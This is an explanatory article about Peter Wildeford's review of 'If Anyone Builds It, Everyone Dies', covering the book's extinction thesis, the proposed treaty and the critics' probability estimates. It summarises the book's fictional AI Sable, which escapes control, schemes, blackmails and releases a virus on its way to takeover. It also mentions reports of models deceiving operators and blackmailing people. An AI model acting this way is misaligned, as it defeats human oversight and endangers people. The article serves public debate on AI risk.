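# Peter Wildeford's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

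## The book's argument and its reviewer

"If We Build AI Superintelligence, Do We All Die?" is Peter Wildeford's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Wildeford published it in *The Power Law*, a Substack newsletter, on 18 September 2025, two days after the book came out. The review's subtitle is "If you're not at least a little doomy about AI, you're not paying attention". According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Wildeford finds the book's central claims overconfident but still considers it "a much-needed missing piece".

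Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research and advocacy organisation in Berkeley, California, and Soares is its president. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky first tried to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. He later decided that such a system might be very hard to control, and turned to making AI safe and warning people about it. The book is about a stage beyond AGI, artificial superintelligence (ASI), which exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Much of its argument is about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. A system that pursues other goals is misaligned.

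### The thesis

The book's title is shorthand for a longer sentence, which Lawfare quotes in full. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if any company or group, anywhere, builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", based on "anything remotely like the present ...", "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They mean the literal death of all humanity.

This is a conditional claim. It gives no date for superintelligence and does not imply that anyone will build it. It also allows that people could survive a superintelligence if its builders used very different methods and understood far more about what they were making. That exception is narrow, because "anything remotely like" would still cover a somewhat better version of today's training.

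Yudkowsky and Soares are much less committal about whether superintelligence is close. On the book's website, their answer to *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* begins "It isn't clear." They say small adjustments to current techniques might be enough, or might produce AIs that can build slightly smarter AIs, which build smarter ones in turn. There may also be obstacles that take an unknown time to overcome. They do hold that the leading laboratories are aiming at superintelligence and making progress.

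Arguments about the book often run two numbers together. P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and people attach different definitions and time limits to it. The thesis concerns a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened: here, extinction given that someone builds superintelligence in the way described. Leaving aside catastrophes that weaker AI might cause, the two are related roughly like this:

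P(doom) ≈ P(someone builds ASI) × P(extinction, given that someone builds it)

Suppose one person thinks superintelligence has a 40% chance of being built this century and a 95% chance of killing everyone if it is. Another person swaps the two numbers, giving it a 95% chance of being built and a 40% chance of killing everyone if it is. Both have a P(doom) of 38%, but only the first comes close to agreeing with Yudkowsky and Soares.

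### From training to extinction

The argument starts with how companies make AI. In ordinary software, programmers write each instruction and can look for the faulty line when the program goes wrong. A modern AI model is a neural network with hundreds of billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers first set the weights randomly, then give the network text to continue and measure how far its prediction is from the real continuation. An automatic procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network can write, translate and program. Later rounds of training reinforce whatever produced good answers or finished tasks.

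Engineers choose the training procedure and the data, and they can read every weight, but they mostly cannot say which weights produce a given behaviour, or why. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe AI as grown, unlike an aircraft or a bridge, which is designed part by part. Engineers do not write a goal into the network, and they cannot inspect it afterwards to check which goal is there.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that networks develop goals because training for success at long, difficult tasks favours systems that keep steering towards an outcome when something gets in the way. A chess program doesn't need feelings to defend its queen or to find a new line of attack when its opponent blocks the old one. In this sense, a system "wants" something if it reliably pushes events in one direction. But training rewards behaviour, and many different inner aims can produce the same good behaviour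 in the situations that come up in training.

Human evolution is the book's main illustration. Natural selection kept the genes of creatures that left more descendants, so in effect it optimised for that alone. But the humans it produced care instead about things like sex, sweet and fatty food, satisfying their curiosity and their children, all of which tended to go with leaving descendants in the conditions our ancestors lived in. People later became clever enough to change those conditions, inventing calorie-free sweeteners and contraception that separates sex from reproduction. They understand what natural selection favoured, but that doesn't make them want it.

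The analogy compares AI training to natural selection, the weights to genes, and the training score to the number of descendants. Training produces drives that are tied to the score only under training conditions. A much more capable system has options that never arose in training, and it may satisfy its drives in ways that don't serve its makers' purposes, just as people use contraception to satisfy their sex drive without reproducing.

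This one case shows that a powerful process of optimisation can produce an intelligent creature with aims other than what the process selected for, but not how often that happens. Unlike natural selection, AI engineers can also look at the result, change the data and train again. So the argument needs a further claim, that engineers working with present knowledge could not tell a system that shares their aims from one that merely scores well. The thesis's condition about "present understanding" matters most for this claim.

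Yudkowsky and Soares next argue that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, because it would by definition be better than people at strategy, science, engineering and persuasion. They do not claim to know how it would win. They compare the conflict to a chess game between a beginner and a grandmaster, in which the beginner cannot predict the moves but can predict the result. The comparison assumes that intelligence matters as much in the physical world as it does in chess, and a reader who doubts that will resist this step of the argument even after accepting the earlier ones.

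The argument does not require the AI to be malicious. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with building a skyscraper where an ant heap used to be: "we're not trying to kill the ants". The builders want the land, and a superintelligence would want the Earth's energy and matter, including the matter in human bodies. Zvi argues more generally that if almost any target is pursued with enough power, the best way to reach it is very unlikely to keep humans around. Earlier AI systems did not run into this because they were too weak to use such solutions.

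The last part of the argument is that engineers usually learn from failure, but here they could not. Developers can test an AI and correct the flaws they find while it is too weak to overpower anyone. But the alignment method must also hold once the AI is strong enough to win, a condition those earlier tests cannot reproduce. If the method turns out to be flawed at that point, nobody will be able to repair it. It would therefore have to work the first time, on a kind of system that no one had been able to study.

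### The story of Sable

The middle part of the book is fiction. A company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable, which escapes human control and eventually causes everyone's death. On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that Sable's strange thinking illustrates how AI is liable to end up with "weird and unintended preferences". They made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge, though not as careful as it should have been, partly because they think that is realistic.

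Yudkowsky and Soares also slowed events down. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which might easily have worked. The story would then have jumped from the start of Chapter 7 to the events of Chapter 9. The authors wanted a version that readers could follow, in which the AI has to scheme for its advantages before it becomes superintelligent. At one stage Sable uses a virus to give itself a reason for taking over. Zvi reports that several readers called this the unrealistic part, because people would probably hand over control without being pushed.

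A story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong as a prediction, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as only one way things might go. It makes the abstract claim that a superintelligence "would win" more concrete. Sable tries several approaches at once, keeps backup plans and expects some of them to fail, so the plot does not depend on an unbroken run of luck. The story cannot settle whether real systems would have such aims, which is a question for the argument about training.

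### The proposed halt

Yudkowsky and Soares propose an internationally enforced halt to work towards superintelligence. Major governments would agree by treaty not to build it and not to let anyone else build it. The halt has to be international because the thesis covers a superintelligence built "anywhere on the planet", so a country that stopped alone would still be at risk from one built elsewhere.

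Enforcement would begin with GPUs, the specialised processors that companies use to train AI. The book suggests international monitoring for anyone who holds more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. An ordinary gaming computer is far below this limit. Nvidia's H100, one of the most common AI chips in mid-2025, cost about $30,000, so eight cost about $240,000. The limit is still very low by the industry's standards. In *More Was Possible*, Collier compares it with the tens of thousands of GPUs used to train a leading model. Owners above the limit could keep their chips if inspectors could see that they were not using them to advance towards superintelligence.

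The book would back the inspections with force as a last resort. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in Reason, quotes the book as saying that a coalition of states should deal with a rogue data centre by "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes". Yudkowsky and Soares would support a strike even if it might risk nuclear war, arguing that "data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons". That comparison depends on the book's thesis, so someone who put the chance of extinction much lower would have to weigh the two dangers again.

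The authors have also published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the book's website. They present it as an illustration and say that they are not policymakers and do not know international law well. Still, the definitions in *Article II* are quite specific. Chips belong to one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their host machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a job over a network. The threshold for a cluster is the combined capacity of 16 H100s, twice the number of chips in the book. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed that threshold, as would every supercomputer.

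MIRI has since developed the idea further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a postponement, potentially of decades, until people have worked out how to deal with the danger. It also asks what governments should do if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%, so the case for a halt need not rest on near-certainty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a later draft lists fifteen articles, the first of them modelled on the opening article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

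| Total operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²² | Training requires monitoring |
| Above 10²³ | No further training of an existing model ("post-training") |
| Above 10²⁴ | No training of any kind |

These limits fit reasonably well with the book's eight-chip threshold. The website's draft treaty rates an H100 at about 990 trillion operations a second, so eight of them at full speed would take about 15 days to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. Real machines run below their rated speed and would take longer. An owner under the book's threshold could therefore do small experiments, but training anything the later draft forbids would be very slow.

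### Peter Wildeford

Wildeford was a forecaster and policy specialist when he reviewed the book. He had worked for five years as a data scientist and software engineer, and he co-founded Rethink Priorities, a research group that looks for ways to do the most good.

Wildeford's best-known forecasting result came after the review. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, announced in *Open Thread 419* that Wildeford had placed first of 2,975 participants in the previous year's contest run by the blog and the forecasting platform Metaculus. He added that Wildeford regularly finishes in the top 20 or so, which makes it unlikely that the win was just one lucky year. Such contests score the probabilities that participants give on questions that resolve within months. Doing well in them is evidence of careful judgement under uncertainty, but no forecaster has a track record on human extinction.

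Wildeford co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation. He was its Chief Advisory Executive until a change of leadership made him Chief Strategy Officer, according to the institute's announcement, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director*. IAPS's profile *Peter Wildeford* gives him the same title. A profile also titled *Peter Wildeford*, from the AI safety fellowship programme MATS, describes his role at IAPS as a past one and lists him as Head of Policy at the AI Policy Network.

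In a job advertisement for a *Vice President of Government Affairs*, the Network describes itself as a bipartisan advocacy organisation in Washington "dedicated to preparing America for the era of artificial superintelligence". Wildeford's four proposals for MATS fellows give an idea of the work. One is a memo for a president who has become alarmed about superintelligence and wants to know, among other things, what the government could verify within 30 days. Another is a study of how the United States investigates plane crashes and what a similar body for AI incidents would need. The third is about protecting the weights of advanced models from theft by foreign states, and the fourth is about turning technical methods for monitoring and containing AI into rules that a government could impose.

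## What Wildeford accepts and what Wildeford disputes

Wildeford shares much of the book's worry and disagrees mainly about how certain the outcome it predicts is. By Zvi's account, he also warns about the costs of shutting down AI development, and he is "very optimistic about AGI/ASI and the future we can create with it". But he thinks that surviving to see that future takes "a healthy dose of paranoia", and he worries that people don't have enough of it yet, so he welcomes the book even though he found it "very depressing".

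### The claims in order

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the premise that superintelligence is possible. Lawfare gives two reasons to believe this: companies could build AI that automates AI research, and no law of physics keeps machine minds below human ones. Wildeford accepts the premise, and his optimism about superintelligence depends on it. He is more sceptical about early dates. "We're not getting AGI in 2027," he wrote on Bluesky in October 2025, though he added that people who thought progress had stopped were also wrong. A few weeks later he judged Anthropic's and OpenAI's talk of automating science within three years too aggressive. His own range was 4 to 20 years, with 90% confidence, but he also asked what would follow if the companies were right. There is little conflict with the book here, because Yudkowsky and Soares say the timing is unclear.

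Wildeford also agrees that training can produce goals nobody chose. Nine days before the review, he argued that AI is not a normal technology, writing that normal technologies don't deceive their operators, blackmail people or "develop goals you never gave them". He made that claim again in *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview he gave after moving to the AI Policy Network.

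But the book's argument also assumes that engineers can't find such goals and train them away, and examples of today's models misbehaving can't establish that with near-certainty.

Wildeford thinks no one should deploy a superintelligence without a working method to align and control it. When OpenAI called this obvious in November 2025, Wildeford agreed, but said he was concerned about the company's record of following through on what it calls obvious.

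The last two steps of the book's argument are that a misaligned superintelligence would win and that everyone would then die. In his 2023 forecasts, Wildeford gave the first a much higher probability than the second.

### Wildeford's probabilities

Wildeford (2023), in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session with readers that July, gave a "very tentative" forecast of how the world would look at the end of 2100:

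| State of the world at the end of 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Broadly like 2023, with no explosive economic growth and no existential disaster | 73% |
| An unaligned rogue AI controls the world | 9% |
| Good for humans, but with some other moral disaster, such as widespread abuse of digital minds | 6% |
| Aligned AI and a really great future | 5% |
| A dictatorship that someone set up by misusing AI controls the world | 4% |
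| Humans are extinct because of a rogue AI | 1% |
| Humans are extinct for some other reason, possibly including other AI scenarios | 2% |

"Broadly like 2023" is a loose standard: he meant as similar as 2023 was to 1946.

Wildeford's P(doom) depends on what counts as doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the term for literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation. Wildeford's figure for 2100 was 1% if only extinction by a rogue AI counts, 10% if a rogue AI's permanent control of the world also counts, and 14% if the dictatorship is included too.

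The gap between 9% and 1% reflects a real disagreement with the book's title, because Wildeford expected some people to be alive in 2100 in most of the futures where a rogue AI took over. One questioner suggested possible reasons: the AI might take decades to kill everyone, it might share some human values, or a ceiling on its intelligence might leave people with some economic role. The first would only delay the deaths past 2100, which is compatible with the book's thesis because the thesis has no deadline, but the other two would contradict it.

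Wildeford also made forecasts about "minimal menace" AI, the researcher Caroline Jeanmaire's term for AI that could cause an existential catastrophe on its own. If people built such a system by the end of 2070, he thought there was a 28% chance that it would lead to an existential catastrophe within the following 100 years. He put the chance of minimal menace AI at 5% before 2035, 20% before 2041, 50% before 2054 and 80% before 2400.

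These figures are reasonably consistent. His probability of minimal menace AI by 2070 must be between 50% and 80%. Taking 28% of that implies an unconditional risk from such systems of between 14% and 22%, over a period that runs well past 2100.

Wildeford's forecasts also imply at least a 23% chance that AI capable of ending civilisation will exist for more than 45 years while life goes on much as before. He gave a 50% chance of such "minimal menace" AI before 2054 and a 73% chance of a fairly ordinary world in 2100, and these must overlap by at least 23 percentage points. Yudkowsky and Soares would find this implication very strange.

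Wildeford's 28% differs from a probability that the book's thesis is true. The figure should be lower because minimal menace AI could be much weaker than a superintelligence, but higher because an existential catastrophe can leave survivors. The thesis also assumes something like present techniques and understanding, whereas Wildeford's condition covered anything people might have learned about alignment by 2070. Someone who expected the techniques to change enough could accept the thesis in full and still give a figure like 28%.

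The numbers also date from 2023, when Wildeford said he was still refining them and might change his mind soon. His later range for automated science suggests that by the end of 2025 he expected progress sooner. That range implies about a 95% chance by 2045, if the 10% probability outside it is split evenly between earlier and later dates. Automating science is a different event from building minimal menace AI, but in 2023 he had given minimal menace AI only a 20% chance before 2041. His risk estimates may also have changed, in either direction.

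### How doubts multiply

A reader can find every step of the book's argument likely and still doubt the conclusion. Suppose the argument has three steps: a superintelligence built with current methods would have aims its makers did not intend, pursuing those aims would mean killing everyone, and nobody could stop it. The figures below are invented, and each is the chance that a step holds if the earlier ones do:

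| Chance of each step | Chance of all three |
|---|---|
| 95% | about 86% |
| 80% | about 51% |
| 50% | 12.5% |

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* puts Yudkowsky's probability of an AI takeover above 98%. Even a 95% probability for each of the three steps gives only about 86% overall. To reach 98%, each step would need a probability of about 99.3%.

Zvi quotes a related complaint about the Sable story from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus says the story has "really long odds" because, among other things, the AI has to decide on biological weapons, its blackmail has to work, and the authorities have to miss all of it.

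One reply is that the steps are not independent. People who multiply 50% by itself three times often forget that their doubts about each step may have the same source. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that alignment is extremely hard, in which case each step has a 95% chance of holding. Otherwise alignment is fairly easy and each step has a 5% chance. Taken alone, every step now looks like a coin toss. But the chance of all three is about 43%, because they tend to hold or fail together:

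0.5 × 0.95³ + 0.5 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.43

Zvi replies to Marcus that an AI could succeed by many routes, as Sable does with its backup plans. If an AI had five independent plans, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

This second reply has the same weakness as the simple multiplication, since plans are not independent either. If an AI can't get much done in the physical world, several of its plans may fail for that one reason, and a failed attempt may put people on guard. Zvi doubts that they would react in time, and thinks it naive to expect them to switch off every server farm at the first sign of trouble. Extra plans also make only the third step more likely. They are not evidence that the AI would have dangerous aims, so a person whose doubts are about training can accept all of this and keep a fairly low estimate.

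### The charge of overconfidence

Critics who call the book overconfident often take the danger seriously. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls an AI takeover plausible and expresses concern that MIRI's overconfidence has made the issue less credible.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare their title to a warning shouted at someone about to drink poison, when nobody would stop to give a probability and an error bar. This is a good defence of the title's wording, because shouting makes sense even if there is only a 20% chance that the glass contains poison. But the comparison assumes that the person shouting has good grounds for thinking it is poison. We know what poison does because people have died of it, while nobody has seen a superintelligence.

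Another defence is that the book's title makes a claim about the world, which is true or false however confident the authors are. A critic who only calls them overconfident hasn't identified a step in their argument that fails. Zvi reports that the journalist Kelsey Piper thinks reviewers should focus on whether the claim is true.

That is fair, but the claim is also very strong and makes no exceptions for luck. Pointing to a plausible way for people to survive therefore challenges the claim itself, as well as the authors' tone.

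Zvi agrees that Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident, but says they are careful not to make their arguments depend on it. This seems right for their basic advice not to build superintelligence. Marcus thinks an AI victory is possible but not inevitable, and Zvi answers that a large chance of losing is reason enough not to build superintelligence. The more drastic parts of the halt, such as air strikes that risk nuclear war, are harder to justify without Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence.

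The day after the review came out, Wildeford warned readers not to let nuance distract them from the bigger picture. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are overconfident, he wrote, scaling AI to superintelligence brings serious dangers, and the overconfidence "that matters most" is the AI companies'. He is right that the companies' mistakes could be harder to undo. If governments halt AI development on Yudkowsky and Soares's advice and the two are wrong, people lose years of benefits and some freedom, but governments can lift the halt, whereas there may be no second attempt if the companies are wrong about their ability to control a superintelligence.

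### How much a forecasting record counts

Wildeford's results in forecasting contests are weaker evidence of his judgment on superintelligence than on most other subjects. Eight days before the review, he published a post about his forecasting strategy titled "Nothing Ever Happens", which had first appeared in The Oracle, the newsletter of the prediction market Polymarket (2025). The title is a half-serious saying among people who bet on news events. Widely discussed wars, resignations and breakthroughs usually don't happen by the deadline, so betting on the status quo tends to pay.

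Wildeford showed the same habit in 2023, when he gave a 73% chance to a fairly ordinary 2100. It works well when a forecaster can look up how often similar things happened before. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of a car insurer, which predicts a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, the "reference class". AI extinction has no reference class, so forecasters choose what to compare it with by intuition. Human extinction has never happened, but nothing more intelligent than people has ever arrived either, and nobody can work out what would follow its arrival by counting past extinctions.

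Forecasters also improve by finding out when they were wrong. In an interview on the Center for AI Policy's podcast, Wildeford said AI was probably better at forecasting than a typical person, because a typical person has little experience. He can get that experience from near-term questions about AI. In October 2025 he predicted that the evaluator METR would find that Claude 4.5's "time horizon", a measure of how long a task the model can complete, was two to four hours. METR's measurement could show whether he was right. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in 2100 in time to learn from it, and Wildeford said that forecasting more than 75 years ahead is very hard.

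A good forecasting record does little to settle whether the book's thesis is right, as the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows. Its participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding results in earlier forecasting contests. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. When the superforecasters assumed that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070, their figure more than quadrupled. Part of their low estimate therefore came from doubt that such technology would arrive by then, and that doubt is no evidence against the book's conditional thesis.

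The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later reported no correlation between participants' accuracy on questions about the next few years and their forecasts of risk over the next eighty years.

There is some reason to trust superforecasters less than usual on AI. Those in the tournament underestimated near-term progress, such as benchmark scores and International Mathematical Olympiad results, by more than the subject experts did. A preference for the status quo would produce this mistake when a technology improves quickly. The mistake casts doubt on low estimates of the chance that anyone will soon build superintelligence, including Wildeford's from 2023. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would kill everyone, since people can underestimate how fast AI improves and still be right about how controllable it is.

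Axios notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Wildeford's forecasting record still makes his alarm more notable, because he usually bets on nothing happening. But his doubts about the book have to be judged on the arguments.

### The costs of a halt

Wildeford's sharpest practical disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about the halt they propose. He warns of the harms a halt would do, which fits his optimism about superintelligence. If superintelligence could bring a very good future, a halt would delay it, potentially by decades, and some people who would have benefited will die before it comes.

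Wildeford had raised other objections in the 2023 question-and-answer session. He guessed that a global moratorium on AGI would not be politically feasible, but thought campaigning for one could still be useful because it would draw attention to AI safety and make other proposals seem more reasonable. He was unsure whether a moratorium was a good idea in itself, and he did not share the view that human survival required an immediate and lengthy one.

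Wildeford's main concern about a moratorium on AI training was a "compute overhang", a buildup of unused computing power. If training stops but companies keep making better chips, a developer could go straight to training a far larger model than any before it when the moratorium ends. Without a moratorium, people would see a series of intermediate models and learn from their failures. A halt could therefore produce the sudden jump in ability that safety researchers most want to avoid.

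The questioner replied that a moratorium should last until there was global consensus that someone had solved alignment. This reply answers the objection only if the moratorium holds. If it collapsed after ten years with alignment still unsolved, the overhang would be at its most dangerous. The international chip monitoring that the book proposes would make cheating harder but would leave many chips in existence.

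Reason quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that their measures "won't make much of a difference in most people's daily lives", and calls this "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". They are probably right about the direct effects, since few people own data-centre chips or do AI research. But this leaves out what Wildeford sees as the largest harm. People would be worse off without a medicine that a more advanced AI would have discovered, even though they would not notice its absence.

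Even if a halt has serious downsides and is unlikely, asking for smaller measures instead is better only if they reduce the risk enough to make up for the lost chance of a halt. Zvi describes a critic, writing as Nomads Vagabonds, who argues that people who fear an apocalypse should stick to politically acceptable ideas because "even a 1% reduction in risk is worth pursuing". The critic compares Yudkowsky and Soares to a watchman who warns of dragons but rejects every cheap defence. Zvi answers that whether the watchman is wrong depends on whether those defences protect anyone from dragons.

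Invented numbers show how two reasonable people could disagree. Both think a campaign for a halt has a 5% chance of success and a campaign for smaller measures, such as safety testing and incident reporting, has a 50% chance. They differ about the danger and about what the smaller measures would achieve:

| | Risk if nothing changes | Risk with a halt | Risk with smaller measures | Expected reduction from campaigning for a halt | Expected reduction from campaigning for smaller measures |
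|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 95% | 15% | 93% | 4 points | 1 point |
| Second person | 30% | 10% | 20% | 1 point | 5 points |

The first person, whose views are close to the book's, should campaign for the halt even though it will probably fail, while the second should campaign for the smaller measures. Wildeford has acted more like the second. In 2023 he donated to three organisations working on AI policy, one of them for its work on the European Union's AI Act, and his later policy proposals cover measures such as incident investigations and protecting model weights.

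In practice, one person can support both smaller changes and the halt. Zvi thinks smaller changes can make more difference than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, and suggests that people who agree should work for those changes while saying that they would also support the halt. He adds that some movements, including abolitionism, won by demanding what most people at first considered unthinkable.

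## How readers responded

Few people responded in public to Wildeford's review, though it interested his subscribers. By late September 2025 it had 73 likes and 26 comments. Of the eight posts on the front page of his newsletter, it had the most comments and the second-most likes, after a post about GPT-5. These counts don't show how many readers agreed with him. Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI do not appear to have answered the review. The closest thing to a reply is a general answer on the book's website, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, where Yudkowsky and Soares write that the book's title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude".

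Zvi gave the review one paragraph, listing it among "guarded positive" reactions. He took its mix of optimism and paranoia as Wildeford's central point and wrote, "This seems like a reasonable take." He endorsed Wildeford's general attitude but did not go through the objections one by one, as he did with Marcus's. Wildeford's position is also fairly close to Zvi's own, since Zvi does not endorse the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares ask for and thinks alignment is somewhat less difficult than they do.

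Wildeford defended the book against Collier, one of its harsher critics. Collier argued that the book's claims depend on a sudden jump in AI's abilities, because gradual progress would give people several chances to get alignment right. An extreme jump of this kind, in which an AI rapidly makes itself far more intelligent, is called "foom". Wildeford wrote that Collier's focus on foom "felt like a large distraction and missed the point of the book". Zvi agreed, and pointed out that Sable, the AI in the book's story, does not foom.

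To explain why gradual progress might not help, Rob Bensinger of MIRI imagines a ruler who gives a general one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly, but there is still a first day when a coup would succeed, and the general's good behaviour before then is poor evidence of what he will do afterwards. Slow growth does give people more time, however. In reply to Collier, Jeffrey Ladish suggested that, before AIs become strongly superhuman, people might use them to help with alignment research. Zvi calls this period a major source of hope, though he expects it to last years, not decades.

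### Other reviewers who shared the alarm

Several other reviewers who take the danger seriously also disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how much people could do with that time. Buck Shlegeris (2025), an AI safety researcher who used to work with them, recommended the first two parts of the book to a general audience in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* but suggested skipping the third, which contains the proposed halt. Kelsey Piper sounded both alarmed and exasperated in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review for The Argument. The philosopher Will MacAskill, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog and a writer called Nostream all thought the risk was real but much lower than the book implies.

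| Reviewer | The thesis | Probability | The halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildeford | Overconfident | 10% that a rogue AI kills everyone or controls the world in 2100 (his 2023 forecast) | Warns about its costs |
| Shlegeris | Sympathetic to a narrow reading, unpersuaded by a broad one | No figure | Prefers incremental measures |
| Piper | Agrees with about half of the argument | No figure | Doubts that a worldwide ban will happen, but wants companies stopped |
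| Nostream | Risk is real but much lower | 10–20% | — |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Rejects near-certainty | 2.6% that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | Prefers alignment research and other measures |
| MacAskill | Finds the arguments weak | 1–10%, depending on the definition | Thinks it very unlikely and possibly harmful |

The probabilities measure different things. Wildeford's covers only the period up to 2100, and both his figure and that of Bentham's Bulldog include futures in which people survive but lose control. None of them is the probability that everyone dies if someone builds superintelligence, which is the book's subject. Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that someone builds superintelligent agents at 90%, so his figure given that someone does is slightly higher than his overall figure, about 2.9%.

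Shlegeris mainly objects that Yudkowsky and Soares move between two versions of their thesis. He is fairly sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with techniques like today's. But superintelligence may arrive after people have lived with quite powerful AI for years and had much more practice at correcting it. To conclude that everyone will die, Yudkowsky and Soares must also show that these changes wouldn't matter, and Shlegeris thinks they barely try. Zvi complains that Shlegeris does not say which changes he expects.

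Ryan Greenblatt gave a more specific answer in the comments on *The title is reasonable* (2025), Raymond Arnold's (Raemon's) defence of the book's title on the forum LessWrong. Greenblatt expects developers to have a huge amount of AI labour before anyone builds superintelligence. He asked whether "anything like current techniques" could still describe the situation after a million AIs, each somewhat smarter than a human, had done the equivalent of 100 years' work on alignment.

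Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, thought developers were very unlikely to get that much work out of AIs without slowing down first. Greenblatt's rough guess at what would remove most of the risk was 100,000 AIs working for the equivalent of 20 years, or about 2 million years of work instead of 100 million. Habryka still disagreed, but found the smaller number less implausible. Their exchange makes Shlegeris's objection easier to assess because it replaces a vague hope that things will be different with an amount of work that developers may or may not have time for. The exchange also assumes that the AIs doing the work are trustworthy, which Greenblatt acknowledged was probably the real point of disagreement.

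Piper instead guesses that the leading laboratories' current projects will produce AIs that are superintelligent in some respects but fall far short of general superintelligence. She says she therefore accepts the book's title but bets that nobody will manage to build "it". Her doubt lowers the first probability in the formula for P(doom), that someone builds superintelligence, while Shlegeris's lowers the second, that everyone then dies.

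Piper has little doubt that a superintelligence with its own long-term goals could defeat people. She compares human plans to contain one to young children's attempts to trick their parents. A child who lies to one parent about what the other said may not know that parents can text each other. She complains that Yudkowsky and Soares barely argue for two of their assumptions: that nobody could soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals beyond that, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. She was unsure before reading the book whether people could shape an AI's goals so that it would not kill them, and the book did not settle the question for her.

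Bentham's Bulldog reaches his low figure by multiplying several chances of escape. He gives training a 70% chance of producing an acceptably aligned AI by default, and researchers a 70% chance of solving the problem if it doesn't. He puts the chance that AI could kill everyone at 80%. He also thinks it about as likely as not that a frightening near miss would lead people to shut AI down first. His total implies a 60% chance of that:

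0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

Each number assumes that the earlier escapes have failed, so multiplying them is legitimate. But the second 70% looks too high, since a failure of ordinary training would suggest that alignment was hard. Replacing it with 40% doubles the total risk to about 5%, still far from the book's near-certainty. Bentham's Bulldog calls himself an optimist by the standards of people who have studied the subject, and notes that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk at about 10% and Scott Alexander at about a third.

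Nostream similarly argues that accepting any one of several differences from the book's picture should lower a reader's estimate of the risk. Zvi replies that breaking one link in a dangerous chain does not make everything fine. He adds that even if he held Nostream's views, he would still want people to hold off on building superintelligence for a while, if that could be arranged. That case for delay depends on the delay reducing the risk.

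MacAskill doubts that a halt would help. He warned that if the leading developers stopped, others could catch up, and the race would then resume with more competitors. This resembles Wildeford's worry about a buildup of unused chips, but it applies mainly to a partial halt, since one that bound every developer would hold back the laggards too. MacAskill later said he favoured government monitoring of computing power and wanted the option to slow AI down. He would combine many smaller measures that each help a little.

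He also fears that the demand for a halt puts people off. He described a conversation with someone who took AI takeover seriously and could have doubled charitable funding for AI safety. This person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, considered that hopeless and was annoyed to hear about it. One conversation is weak evidence about public opinion, and Piper reports that Yudkowsky thinks people who say AI might end life on Earth may be more persuasive if they ask for a ban than if they ask for voluntary audits. She says she has no idea who is right.

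Piper does not expect a worldwide ban without proof that superintelligence is possible, close and uncontrollable, but she thinks governments should forbid companies to build it and work with other countries to stop it elsewhere. She argues that if Microsoft had a nuclear weapons programme, nobody would wonder for long whether the company was exaggerating its progress. Of these reviewers, she comes closest to supporting the halt, though she finds large gaps in the argument for it.

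### The complaint about sympathetic critics

Some of the book's defenders were bothered less by its opponents than by reviewers who shared its alarm but spent most of their space on disagreements. The writer Aella, whom Zvi calls a biased source, imagined a scientist who writes a book warning the public about an approaching asteroid. Other scientists don't dispute the asteroid's path, but publish essays saying the book isn't very good and the asteroid is 20% slower than he claims. Aella wanted more reviewers to begin by saying that they, too, were very worried about the asteroid.

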